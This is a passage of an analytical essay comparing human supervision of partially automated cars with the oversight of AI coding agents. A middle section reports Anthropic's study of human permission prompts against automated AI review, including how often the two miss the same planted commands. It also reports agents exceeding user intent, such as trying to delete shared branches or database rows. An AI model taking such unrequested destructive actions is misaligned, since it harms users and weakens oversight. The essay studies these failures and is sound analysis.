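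Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. They divided 29 drivers into three groups, which drove different versions of the Volvo's software. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted.

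In two of the groups, drivers were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. Throughout the month, drivers in the remaining group were distracted more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. Their cars had updated attention reminders, but the researchers had also chosen these drivers because they drove a lot on highways, so the study can't show whether the new reminders helped. Reagan and colleagues suggest that people who often drive where the system works well may stop paying attention sooner.

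IIHS and the AgeLab also studied 14 first-time users of a supervised system during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored attention only through a sensor that detected slight turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the car displayed a reminder, then gave louder and more urgent warnings, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

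The volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half of the warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. They let the warnings escalate 72 times. Sixteen of those escalations ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26% while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how to respond to the reminders in time to prevent escalation, but the researchers found that they looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often during the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them. A company that tracked only escalated warnings might mistake this change for greater attentiveness.

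All these studies are small, and the cars are several years old. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel, and IIHS now expects carmakers to monitor drivers more closely. According to *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025), the institute wants the car to track the driver's eyes, head and hands, give two kinds of alert within 10 to 15 seconds, and begin slowing down within 35 seconds if the driver doesn't respond. At 65 mph a car travels more than 900 feet in ten seconds, so a driver could still miss an error even with a system that meets these requirements.

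### Recognizing a danger and having time to react

A driver can also look straight at a danger and fail to react. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) demonstrated this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes while following another car. The car in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid.

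Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers explicitly told them about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 39%. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the obstacle but didn't understand that they had to act, probably because they expected the car to deal with it.

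In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues studied 76 drivers in the same situation and found that requiring hands on the wheel didn't change how they responded. A hidden person simulated the automation, so the researchers could control how it behaved.

Drivers might behave differently on a public road than on a test track. People may assume that researchers wouldn't let them get hurt, and hitting a garbage bag may seem less serious than hitting a car. But the drivers had supervised the system for only half an hour, whereas a car's owner may use one for years without an emergency.

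Victor and colleagues recommended that designers either avoid relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car needs an active driver who shares control. This advice would rule out a product that feels able to drive itself but can't. It is hard to follow when building partial autonomy for a broad domain, because a supervised system feels more independent as it improves.

Even drivers who recognize a danger may do so too late. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers began to respond significantly later when supervising than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent. Supervising drivers lose some of this advantage because they first have to decide whether the car will respond.

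*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that it is unfair to hold supervising drivers fully responsible for delayed responses. Minds wander during monotonous driving, and a sudden failure may not leave drivers enough time to understand the situation and respond well.

Bainbridge was stricter about plants that can fail within seconds. She argued that these plants need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build one if engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

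### Whether supervised driving reduces crashes

A supervised system might keep its distance and stay in its lane so reliably that the car is safer even if the driver is more distracted. Crash records can test whether the car is safer, but they can't measure the miss rate separately.

IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute have studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's supervised system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMW's supervised system also had no statistically significant benefit beyond that of the car's other safety features.

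Insurance claims include many low-speed collisions in places where people rarely use these systems, which could hide a benefit on highways. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore examined police-reported crashes per mile, using records from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. It covered rear-end collisions and unintended lane departures, the two kinds of crash that a supervised system is most likely to prevent.

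Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and those that also had ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. Something else about the cars with ProPILOT Assist or their owners probably accounted for much of the additional reduction, because the system's apparent benefit was about as large on slow roads, where drivers had little reason to switch it on and its lane centering often couldn't work.

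Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the differences were greatest in the dark and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them. For BMW, Cicchino looked only at lane departures and again found no significant benefit. Cars with BMW's supervised system also had better emergency braking, so she couldn't isolate the system's effect on rear-end crashes.

The studies are seriously limited because researchers knew which cars had a supervised system but not whether it was on when a car crashed. The cars are also old, and their systems were designed mainly for highways, so we can learn little from the results about newer software that drives on city streets. Moore estimates that supervised systems limited to interstates could address only 6% of crashes and 7% of deaths. A system that works everywhere could in principle prevent many more, but its driver has to supervise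 it in harder situations.

IIHS hasn't changed its view since. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* (June 2026), Jessica Jermakian, the institute's senior vice president for vehicle research, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centering, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology."

Some evidence is more favorable. Cicchino cites a field study in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with General Motors' supervised system on than when driving manually. Carmakers and the US road safety regulator share data through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Its paper *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* found significant reductions in relevant injury crashes for several technologies, including lane centering. Cars with lane centering usually have emergency features too, so it is difficult to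 tell how much of the benefit comes from supervised driving.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) combined equipment data on 98 million vehicles with records of 21.2 million crashes. Cars with a package of lane assistance features, including lane centering, made up an unusually large share of single-vehicle road departures among drivers aged 65 and older. The cause might be a weakness in the technology or differences between people who buy it and people who don't. The study can't show which, because PARTS didn't know whether the features were on and didn't estimate how effective they were.

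The crash evidence doesn't show that supervised driving is generally more dangerous than manual driving, but it also doesn't support the claim that a supervisor and a driving system together are much safer than a driver with good emergency braking. The car may make fewer mistakes while the driver pays less attention, so that the two effects offset each other, or people may not use the systems enough for either effect to show.

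In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS found that Waymo's cars, operating with no supervisor, had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police than human drivers did, over about 50 million miles. This doesn't measure the benefit of removing the supervisor, because IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers in general, some of them drunk or tired. Cicchino, by contrast, compared cars of the same make with different equipment.

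### Manual and automated review of an AI agent

When Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows a permission prompt, it waits for an answer before it takes the action. This gives the user time to think, which a driver supervising a car may not have. The user still has to read the request and recognize whether it is dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) compared human approval with automated review, in which a second AI model allows or blocks an action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who were told they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

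Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval was harmless because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated review on the same commands.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and automated review blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that automated review blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped 6 that automated review allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

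| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 910 of the 1,053 commands (86.4%), while automated review missed 116 (11.0%). If each command had needed approval from both, they would have missed 110 (10.4%). Adding automated review to a human supervisor would therefore have prevented most of the testers' misses, but adding a human to automated review would have prevented only 6 of its 116.

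Testers and automated review also tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that automated review blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that automated review missed, instead of 6. A company that multiplied the two miss rates would therefore underestimate how often both checks miss the same command.

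Testers also became less careful during a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while automated review performed the same throughout. This resembles the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described. But fatigue explains only a small part of the testers' failures, because they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

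The decline might not be due entirely to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, people who approve everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing the command. The study also doesn't show whether the testers failed to read the command or read it without recognizing the danger. Warnings that are easier to understand would help only in the second case.

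### Weighing the August 2026 results

The vendor's role put some distance between Anthropic and the data, but Anthropic commissioned the study and published it a week before starting to make automated review the default. The company had a commercial reason to want a good result. To check how well the test represents ordinary work, independent researchers would need the list of commands and the full procedure.

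The testers were also not working in their own codebases. Developers who could lose their own work or their employer's data may read prompts more carefully, and they might recognize a dangerous command more easily because they know the project. But even if they stopped three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59%.

A reviewer that blocked everything would stop every harmful action, so judging one also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an earlier version of automated review on 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary use. The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

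The same version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, automated review identified the action as risky but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

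Users have an advantage as supervisors here because they know what they meant. Some of the 52 actions were in the sample because an Anthropic employee had refused them. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers.

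Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use. An AI model rated how severe any harm was, and how explicitly the user had requested the action, in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Severe, unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review.

This comparison involved real work, but it is weaker evidence about cause than the controlled study. Users chose their own review method, so those who chose automated review may have had different habits or easier tasks. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions under automated review, the share with serious harm would look smaller even if the method prevented no harm. The result is consistent with the controlled study but doesn't establish that automated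 review cuts harm by more than half.

Anthropic's data on ordinary use suggest that many people don't want to supervise. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 62% have at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But people who turn off prompts can't catch problems the prompts would have shown them.

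A company could use Anthropic's method to measure its own miss rate by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests and counting how often its staff approve them. This avoids Bainbridge's objection to deliberate failures because it doesn't make the agent itself less reliable, although staff who expect such tests may behave differently.

### Intervening instead of approving every step

People may still be able to supervise agents even though permission prompts have worked poorly. Instead of approving every action, a person can supervise an agent as a manager supervises an employee, by agreeing on a plan, checking progress and interrupting when something looks wrong. This requires fewer decisions and leaves more time for each one.

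Anthropic's figures give this idea some support. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of requests for single actions. A plan describes the work at a level people can understand, and they can judge it against what they want, which they know better than the agent does. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect danger. To test that fairly, researchers could plant dangerous steps in both plans and requests for single actions, then compare how often people miss them.

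Driving research also suggests that people pay more attention when they take part. Some partial automation systems switch off when the driver adjusts the steering, while others allow small corrections and keep steering afterward. IIHS found that drivers with the second kind were more likely to stay engaged, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. This fits Victor and colleagues' advice that drivers should share control.

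A plan can sound harmless and still involve a dangerous step that nobody mentioned. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, but the agent also tried to delete branches on the shared server. Someone who had approved the plan could have stopped this only by noticing the actual command.

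When the supervisor isn't paying attention, an agent that needs approval waits, while one that runs until someone intervenes keeps going. Intervention therefore works best when mistakes develop slowly or can be reversed. If an agent can delete a database in a second, a person who checks its work every ten minutes will find out too late to stop it.

People could instead choose the goals and review plans while automated review checks individual actions. Automatic emergency braking already divides the work in a similar way, with a person driving and a machine watching for a rare danger. Unlike supervised driving, it has clearly reduced crashes in the IIHS studies. But 110 of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study got past both the testers and automated review, so the company would still need permissions that prevent the agent from taking the most damaging actions.

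## Whether supervised driving everywhere leads to driverless driving

Tesla has always described the need for a person at the wheel as temporary. In Musk's 2016 plan, drivers would supervise until the software was good enough, and then they could sleep on the way to work. The weaknesses of human supervision will matter for only a few more years if Tesla can soon remove the driver, but otherwise its customers will have to keep supervising despite them.

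The harm formula shows how large this step is. In the earlier invented example, a supervisor who missed 1 error in 20 kept the harm rate to 1 trip in 10,000. Without that supervisor, engineers would have to make errors 20 times rarer to keep the harm rate the same. A good safety record under supervision therefore doesn't show that a car is ready to drive alone, because the supervisor prevented some of the harm.

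### The argument for starting everywhere

The first argument for the broad path is that a large customer fleet can collect data on more rare situations than a company's own cars could. Tesla's customers had driven 6 billion miles with the supervised software by October 2025, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Something that happens once in 10 million miles would have come up about 600 times over that distance, but only about 20 times in the roughly 200 million miles Waymo has driven without a driver. Customers also drive in places where no taxi company would bother to test.

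Supporters then argue that one general model can learn from all this driving and needs no local preparation. Tesla uses an "end-to-end" neural network, which takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs steering commands. Its engineers don't write separate rules for each city. If the network has learned from junctions in thousands of towns, it should be able to handle a junction that was not in its training data, much as someone who learned to drive in Ohio can drive in Oregon.

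The argument also assumes that errors keep falling as the data and the models grow. If engineers halved the error rate every year, errors would become 20 times rarer in a little over four years. But the work may get harder once the common problems are fixed, because fixing each remaining problem removes very few errors.

Finally, the company removes the supervisor everywhere at once. In AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Musk said that a software update would make millions of existing cars self-driving. Tesla had prepared for this by building the necessary computer into every car, whether or not the buyer paid for the software. Fortune (2025) reported that the first robotaxis in Austin were, in Musk's words, "unmodified Tesla cars".

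This last step requires an error rate that is low enough in every place where customers drive, not just on average. If the software is ready for dry suburban streets but not for a snowy city center, Tesla can remove the supervisor only in the suburbs, and it needs a boundary to keep the driverless cars there. It would then be following the narrow strategy, even though it had built the software using the broad one.

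### The argument for starting without a driver

Waymo bases its case on a different claim about data, that some failures appear only when nobody is at the wheel. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which the company published in August 2026, calls improving a driver-assistance system until it is fully autonomous a "false summit". Waymo argues that driving without a human driver reveals new situations that people or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

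The July 4 jam in San Francisco is a good example. A person in a stuck Waymo could have driven it out of the way even without a phone signal. A supervised fleet could have passed through the same park every year and produced no record of this failure, because its drivers would have moved the cars before a jam formed.

Supervised driving also gives engineers an incomplete record of the errors it reveals. When a driver takes over, nobody finds out what the car would have done next. It might have crashed, or it might have braked on its own half a second later. Engineers can estimate the outcome in a simulator, but the estimate depends on how realistically the simulated traffic reacts. Waymo also relies heavily on simulation, so the two strategies differ in degree on this point.

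The narrow path also depends on a company being able to extend a validated system city by city. Most of what makes a car safe in Phoenix should also make it safe in Dallas, so the company only has to check what differs. Expansion speeds up if each new city takes less work than the last, but covering a country could take decades if every city brings new problems.

### Waymo's ten lessons and its interest in them

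Besides the false summit, three of the ten lessons count against Tesla's approach, and one of them concerns sensors. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Cameras can read signs and traffic-light colors, lidar measures shapes to the millimeter, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that better AI can't make up for something the sensors never detected.

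Waymo prepares detailed maps before it opens a service and uses them as one more input. They are most useful when visibility is poor or a junction is complicated. With the maps, the car can focus its computing power on whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

Waymo also insists on an independent check of the car's plans because, it says, engineers can't easily tell how a pure end-to-end network reached a decision. A separate system compares every path the driving software proposes with physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if the path would break a limit or risk a collision. This resembles automated review of an AI agent's commands and may have the same weakness. The checker also uses AI, and if it works from the same sensor data as the driving software, both could overlook the same pedestrian.

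Tesla could accept most of the remaining lessons. Waymo has replaced many specialized models with a few large ones because it found that the patchwork became impossible to maintain. It tests the software in simulations where other traffic reacts to the car. An AI "critic" searches recorded and simulated driving for mistakes, and engineers use its findings to retrain the models. Waymo calls this repeating cycle a data flywheel. Slower models that handle both images and language help interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. The last lesson concerns governance, where Waymo combines its measurements with expert judgment before it decides to deploy.

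Several of these methods bring Waymo closer to Tesla. Waymo now wants the data "rather than brittle human priors" to determine what matters on the road, which is the same argument that advocates of end-to-end driving make. The companies still disagree about what to place around the large model and whether supervised miles can prove that it is ready to drive without supervision.

Waymo has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. As Axios points out, the safety standards it recommends favor a company with years of testing behind it, and regulators who adopted them would make it harder for newer rivals to qualify. Thirumalai said that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. That experience is relevant, but Waymo gave no test results, and its engineers worked with the models they had at the time. The company also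 never tried to improve a driver-assistance system with millions of customers, since Google dropped the idea after a trial among its own staff. Waymo's success shows that its own route works, but not that improving driver assistance can't also lead to driverless driving.

### Waymo's expansion and crash record

Waymo expanded from one group of Phoenix suburbs in 2020 to 14 cities by September 2026, slowly at first and then much faster. By August 2026, it had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. In one week of October 2026, it added nearly 250 square miles, about ten times the area in which Tesla had started in Houston that April. This growth fits the premise that a validated system gets easier to extend, although Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in May shows that a company may also have to stop driving on roads where it already operates.

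The crash record is the stronger part of Waymo's case. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025) covers driverless trips up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, but there were so few of these that the true reduction could be quite different.

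The comparison depends on the human benchmark. The researchers took crashes from police records for the same areas and left out freeways, where Waymo was not yet carrying the public. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human figures to account for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. These adjustments are reasonable, but each one involves judgment, and the researchers worked for Waymo. One of them, Trent Victor, had earlier led the test-track experiments on supervising drivers.

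Two other comparisons make it less likely that the result comes from a generous benchmark. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars, many of which have automatic emergency braking, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Liability claims mostly reflect who was at fault, so crashes caused by other drivers mostly don't count against Waymo. The 68% reduction found by IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, is smaller but still large.

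None of these studies provides much evidence about deaths, because even over 200 million miles human drivers would average only about two fatal accidents.

The studies by Waymo's researchers also end before the company reached most of its 14 cities. They show that its cars were safe in places where it had operated for some time and on the kinds of road it had chosen. They are weaker evidence that its cars are just as safe during their first month in a new city, which the premise about extension requires. Researchers could test this by comparing crash rates in each city's early months with the rates in Phoenix at the same time.

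### Tesla's supervised fleet

Tesla's supervised product has spread as quickly as the argument for the broad path requires. Tesla counted 1.48 million active subscriptions in mid-2026. By the end of September it had 1.74 million, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a report from the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology. More than three-quarters of new Teslas in North America came with a subscription. The software was available in nine European Union countries, where more than 100,000 users had driven about 100 million miles with it.

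No rival has data from supervised driving on Tesla's scale, so the premise about data holds. It is harder to tell whether errors have fallen steadily, because crash rates under supervision reflect the drivers as well as the software. A better test would be a consistent record of how often drivers had to intervene to prevent harm, broken down by road type and software version and checked by someone outside Tesla.

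Musk's forecasts are only indirect evidence. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas — again* (2026), he promised full autonomy by 2018, a million robotaxis by 2020 and unsupervised driving by June 2025. In April 2026 he forecast that customers' cars would get unsupervised driving in the fourth quarter of that year, adding that he was "just guessing". His estimate of the data needed has also grown. Tesla's customers had reached the 6 billion miles set out in his 2016 plan by October 2025, but in January 2026 he said the company needed 10 billion.

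The missed dates suggest that nobody at Tesla could predict from the number of miles driven when errors would be rare enough to remove supervision. A company on the broad path needs to know this, because it can't safely find out by removing supervision from all its cars to see how often they crash. The missed dates don't prove that the software stopped improving, though, and Musk may simply be a poor forecaster.

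### Maps and older cars

The claim that a general model needs no local preparation has weakened. For years Musk argued that self-driving systems that depend on maps are brittle. *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that Tesla was building its own maps after an investor complained about wrong speed limits, parking and routes. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, said the maps would use information from the whole fleet. They will first help with the beginning and end of trips, in version 15 of the software, and take over navigation and parking in the following months.

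Lambert concludes that Tesla's cars now do the same job as Waymo's and dismisses the remaining differences between the two kinds of map, but one of those differences matters here. If customers' cars gather the map as they drive, Tesla can map every town where it has enough customers without sending a team to each. The general model would then depend on local knowledge, but the company could still collect that knowledge in all those towns at once. Tesla has, however, given up the stronger claim that a car can work out everything it needs from what its cameras see at the moment.

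Tesla can no longer remove the supervisor from every car at once either, because many of its older cars lack the hardware. Musk had said that cars with the Hardware 3 computer would be able to drive themselves, and some owners paid up to $10,000 for the software. In April 2026 he said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability", according to The Driven (2026). It has an eighth of the memory bandwidth of the next version, so it can't move data fast enough for the larger models. Those owners would have to trade in their cars or have them refitted at new workshops. The premise could still hold for newer cars, but Tesla's mistake about Hardware 3 is some reason to doubt it.

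### Tesla's driverless taxis

When Tesla removed the driver, it began with small areas. Its first zone in Houston covered about 25 square miles in the northwest of the metropolitan area, miles from downtown. An enlarged zone in October reached downtown and the suburb of Bellaire, but Lambert reported that a public tracker showed only 34 driverless cars serving it. By then the service was running in six metropolitan areas. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the taxis kept to low-speed routes, largely stayed off highways and avoided the harder parts of town. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a driver still sat in every car.

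Musk had predicted much faster growth. According to Electrek (2026), he said the taxis would cover half of the US population by the end of 2025, but by then they served only part of Austin. Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reported in July that the company had reached only a handful of other cities, all in Texas and Florida. On Tesla's earnings call that month (transcript from AllMind), Musk said the company was expanding as fast as it could without hurting anyone, because regulators would clamp down after even one injury. He also said the miles driven were growing by more than 10% a week.

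This caution is sensible, and a company on the narrow path reasons the same way. Tesla limits its taxis to selected parts of a few cities for fear of injuring someone, which suggests it is not confident that the error rate is low enough on every road.

Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin on September 3. By early December it had added Dallas and planned to start in Miami on December 10. The Cybercab can't be supervised in the usual sense, because it has no steering wheel or pedals for a passenger to correct it with. Tesla has therefore committed itself to driverless operation in these cities in a way it had not with the Model Y, where it could always put a driver back behind the wheel.

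### What the 10 million miles might include

On December 2, Tesla announced that its taxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari pointed out that the company didn't specify whether the total included rides with a supervisor in the car or tests before the paid service began. This matters because only miles without a supervisor expose the failures that Waymo describes.

A rough estimate from earlier figures is that the announced 10 million miles could all be driverless, but only if Tesla's driverless mileage grew at a faster weekly rate in the autumn. Tesla had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, about eight times as many as a quarter earlier. At that growth rate, about 17% a week, the total would have been a little over 8 million nine weeks later. Reaching 10 million would have taken growth of almost 20% a week.

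It could also include a lot of supervised driving. By October 2025 the taxis had covered more than a million miles with drivers in the Bay Area, and a quarter of a million in Austin. Webull's summary of that month's call labels the Austin miles "unsupervised", although Tesla employees were still riding in the cars. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, wrote in April 2026 that people were often supervising supposedly unsupervised rides from outside the car. If they were ready to stop the car within seconds, the rides wouldn't count as fully autonomous under the test proposed earlier.

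| | Waymo | Tesla's taxi service | Tesla's supervised software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | 14 cities (September 2026) | Parts of six metropolitan areas (October 2026) | Almost anywhere in approved countries |
| Size | About 3,000 vehicles (February 2026) | More than 1,300 vehicles (December 2026) | 1.74 million active subscriptions (September 2026) |
| Distance | More than 200 million driverless miles (August 2026) | Nearly 2 million driverless miles (September 2026); 10 million "autonomous" miles (December 2026) | 6 billion miles (October 2025) |

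Kothari says Tesla has grown much faster than Waymo did at first. Waymo needed ten years to reach 10 million autonomous miles and one more year to reach 20 million. It had driven those 20 million miles by 2020, mostly with test drivers at the wheel. If all of Tesla's miles were driverless, the comparison understates its achievement.

The customer fleet may have helped, since it let Tesla start with software already trained on billions of miles of driving. But Tesla also started about 15 years after Google, when chips and AI methods were far better and a rival had already shown regulators and passengers what a driverless taxi was. The mileage totals don't show how much each of these factors contributed, or how safe the taxis are. Ten million driverless miles would be enough to compare ordinary crashes with a human benchmark if Tesla published the necessary data, but far too few to compare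 deaths.

### Wayve as a second test

Tesla has both a general model and a very large customer fleet, so its record doesn't show how much the model could do without the fleet. Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving software and licenses it to carmakers instead of building its own cars, comes closer to testing the model separately. Axios reports that Wayve, Tesla and the developer Waabi have gone further than Waymo in giving the whole driving task to one network.

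Wayve trained its software mainly on British roads. In 2025 the company reported that the model had adapted to driving in the United States after about 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks. The cars had to drive on the other side of the road and obey different signs and right-of-way rules. A model that can adapt to these changes with so little local data has probably learned something general about traffic. This is good evidence for the premise, since Wayve had no customer fleet to supply every local detail.

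But safety drivers supervised those cars. A model can drive well enough in a new country to impress the person at the wheel and still make a dangerous error every few thousand miles. Wayve's result shows that a general model can quickly reach a supervised standard in a new place, but not that it can make the further reduction in errors, perhaps twentyfold or more, needed to remove the driver.

The company makes the same distinction in its commercial plans. Nissan announced in April 2025 that its next supervised driving system would use Wayve's software from the 2027 financial year. Two months later, Uber and Wayve announced plans for a driverless trial in a single city, London. Nissan also plans to include lidar in its system, so a carmaker can accept the case for a general model without accepting Tesla's view that cameras are enough.

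### Customers' cars from the second quarter of 2027

On Tesla's October 21, 2026 earnings call, Elluswamy said customers' cars would drive without supervision in the second quarter of 2027. He was answering a question that small shareholders had voted near the top of the list. Lambert reported that he described owners adding their cars to the taxi fleet that Tesla manages. A customer's car would therefore drive unsupervised only in the zones where Tesla's taxis already work, and owners who live elsewhere would still have to watch the road.

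*Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that the first of these cars would be Model Ys running version 15 of the software, and that Tesla had not explained what owners would earn or how insurance would work. The date is also later than Musk predicted in July 2025, when he said "confidently" that owners could add their cars in 2026 (Fortune, 2025).

One reading of the plan is that Tesla has converged on the narrow strategy. It draws a boundary, avoids difficult roads, keeps remote staff ready to help, and widens the area as it gains confidence. The customer owns the car, but Tesla decides where it may drive alone. The other reading is that the zones are a brief final test of software that is nearly ready everywhere. Tesla would use a few cities to confirm that the software works without a driver, then remove the boundaries. The cars and much of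 the software are the same inside and outside the zones, so in principle Tesla could expand them quickly.

The two readings predict different rates of expansion, but the figures Tesla prefers to publish won't be enough to tell which is right. Miles driven can grow by 10% a week while the cars stay on the same streets. The number of vehicles can also grow without expansion, because once owners can join, Tesla could add tens of thousands of cars without covering any new roads. Musk also has a personal reason to want a large fleet, since one target in his pay package is a million robotaxis in operation.

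The area served and the kinds of road included are more informative. The contiguous United States covers about 3 million square miles. If Tesla added 250 square miles every week, the amount Waymo added in its busy week in October, it would need about 230 years to cover them. Even if it skipped the deserts, a company expanding at a steady rate like this would clearly not be about to drive everywhere. If Tesla instead started with 1,000 square miles (an invented figure) and enlarged the area by 10% a week, it would cover the country in about 84 weeks. The two patterns of growth would already look very different within a year of the first customers' cars joining.

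A second sign is how much local testing Tesla does before it removes the supervisor in a new place. If it sends its own cars to each city and tests them for months, the general model is only a good starting point for the narrow path. If it removes the supervisor in towns where only customers have driven its cars, including on the highways there, then supervised driving has led to driverless driving as the broad path's supporters predicted.

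Tesla may be ready for a state that hasn't approved its cars, so slow national growth could reflect the law more than the software. Texas is a fairer test because it places fewer restrictions on driverless cars and Tesla already operates in three of its largest cities. If Tesla's service areas there merge and reach the small towns and rural highways by the end of 2027, the geofences were a stage in turning supervised driving everywhere into driverless driving. If owners in most of Texas still have to watch the road by then, Tesla has so far removed the driver only as Waymo did, within limited areas. In December 2026 the evidence favored the second interpretation, since every fully driverless Tesla service had begun inside a geofence and was still confined to one.

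## Which path AI agent products are taking

In June 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had led the AI team behind Tesla's Autopilot, urged makers of AI agents to start with partial autonomy. He was speaking at a startup school run by the investment firm Y Combinator, and *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) reproduces his slides with notes. He was recommending the broad path, in which the agent can attempt almost anything and a person checks its work. Coding agents began that way, but their makers have since automated much of the checking.

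### Karpathy's case for partial autonomy

Karpathy's main argument was that a demonstration, which has to work only once, can come years before a product that works every time. In 2014 he rode in a prototype of what is now Waymo's car. It needed no interventions, and he thought self-driving had arrived, but the public couldn't ride without a driver until 2020.

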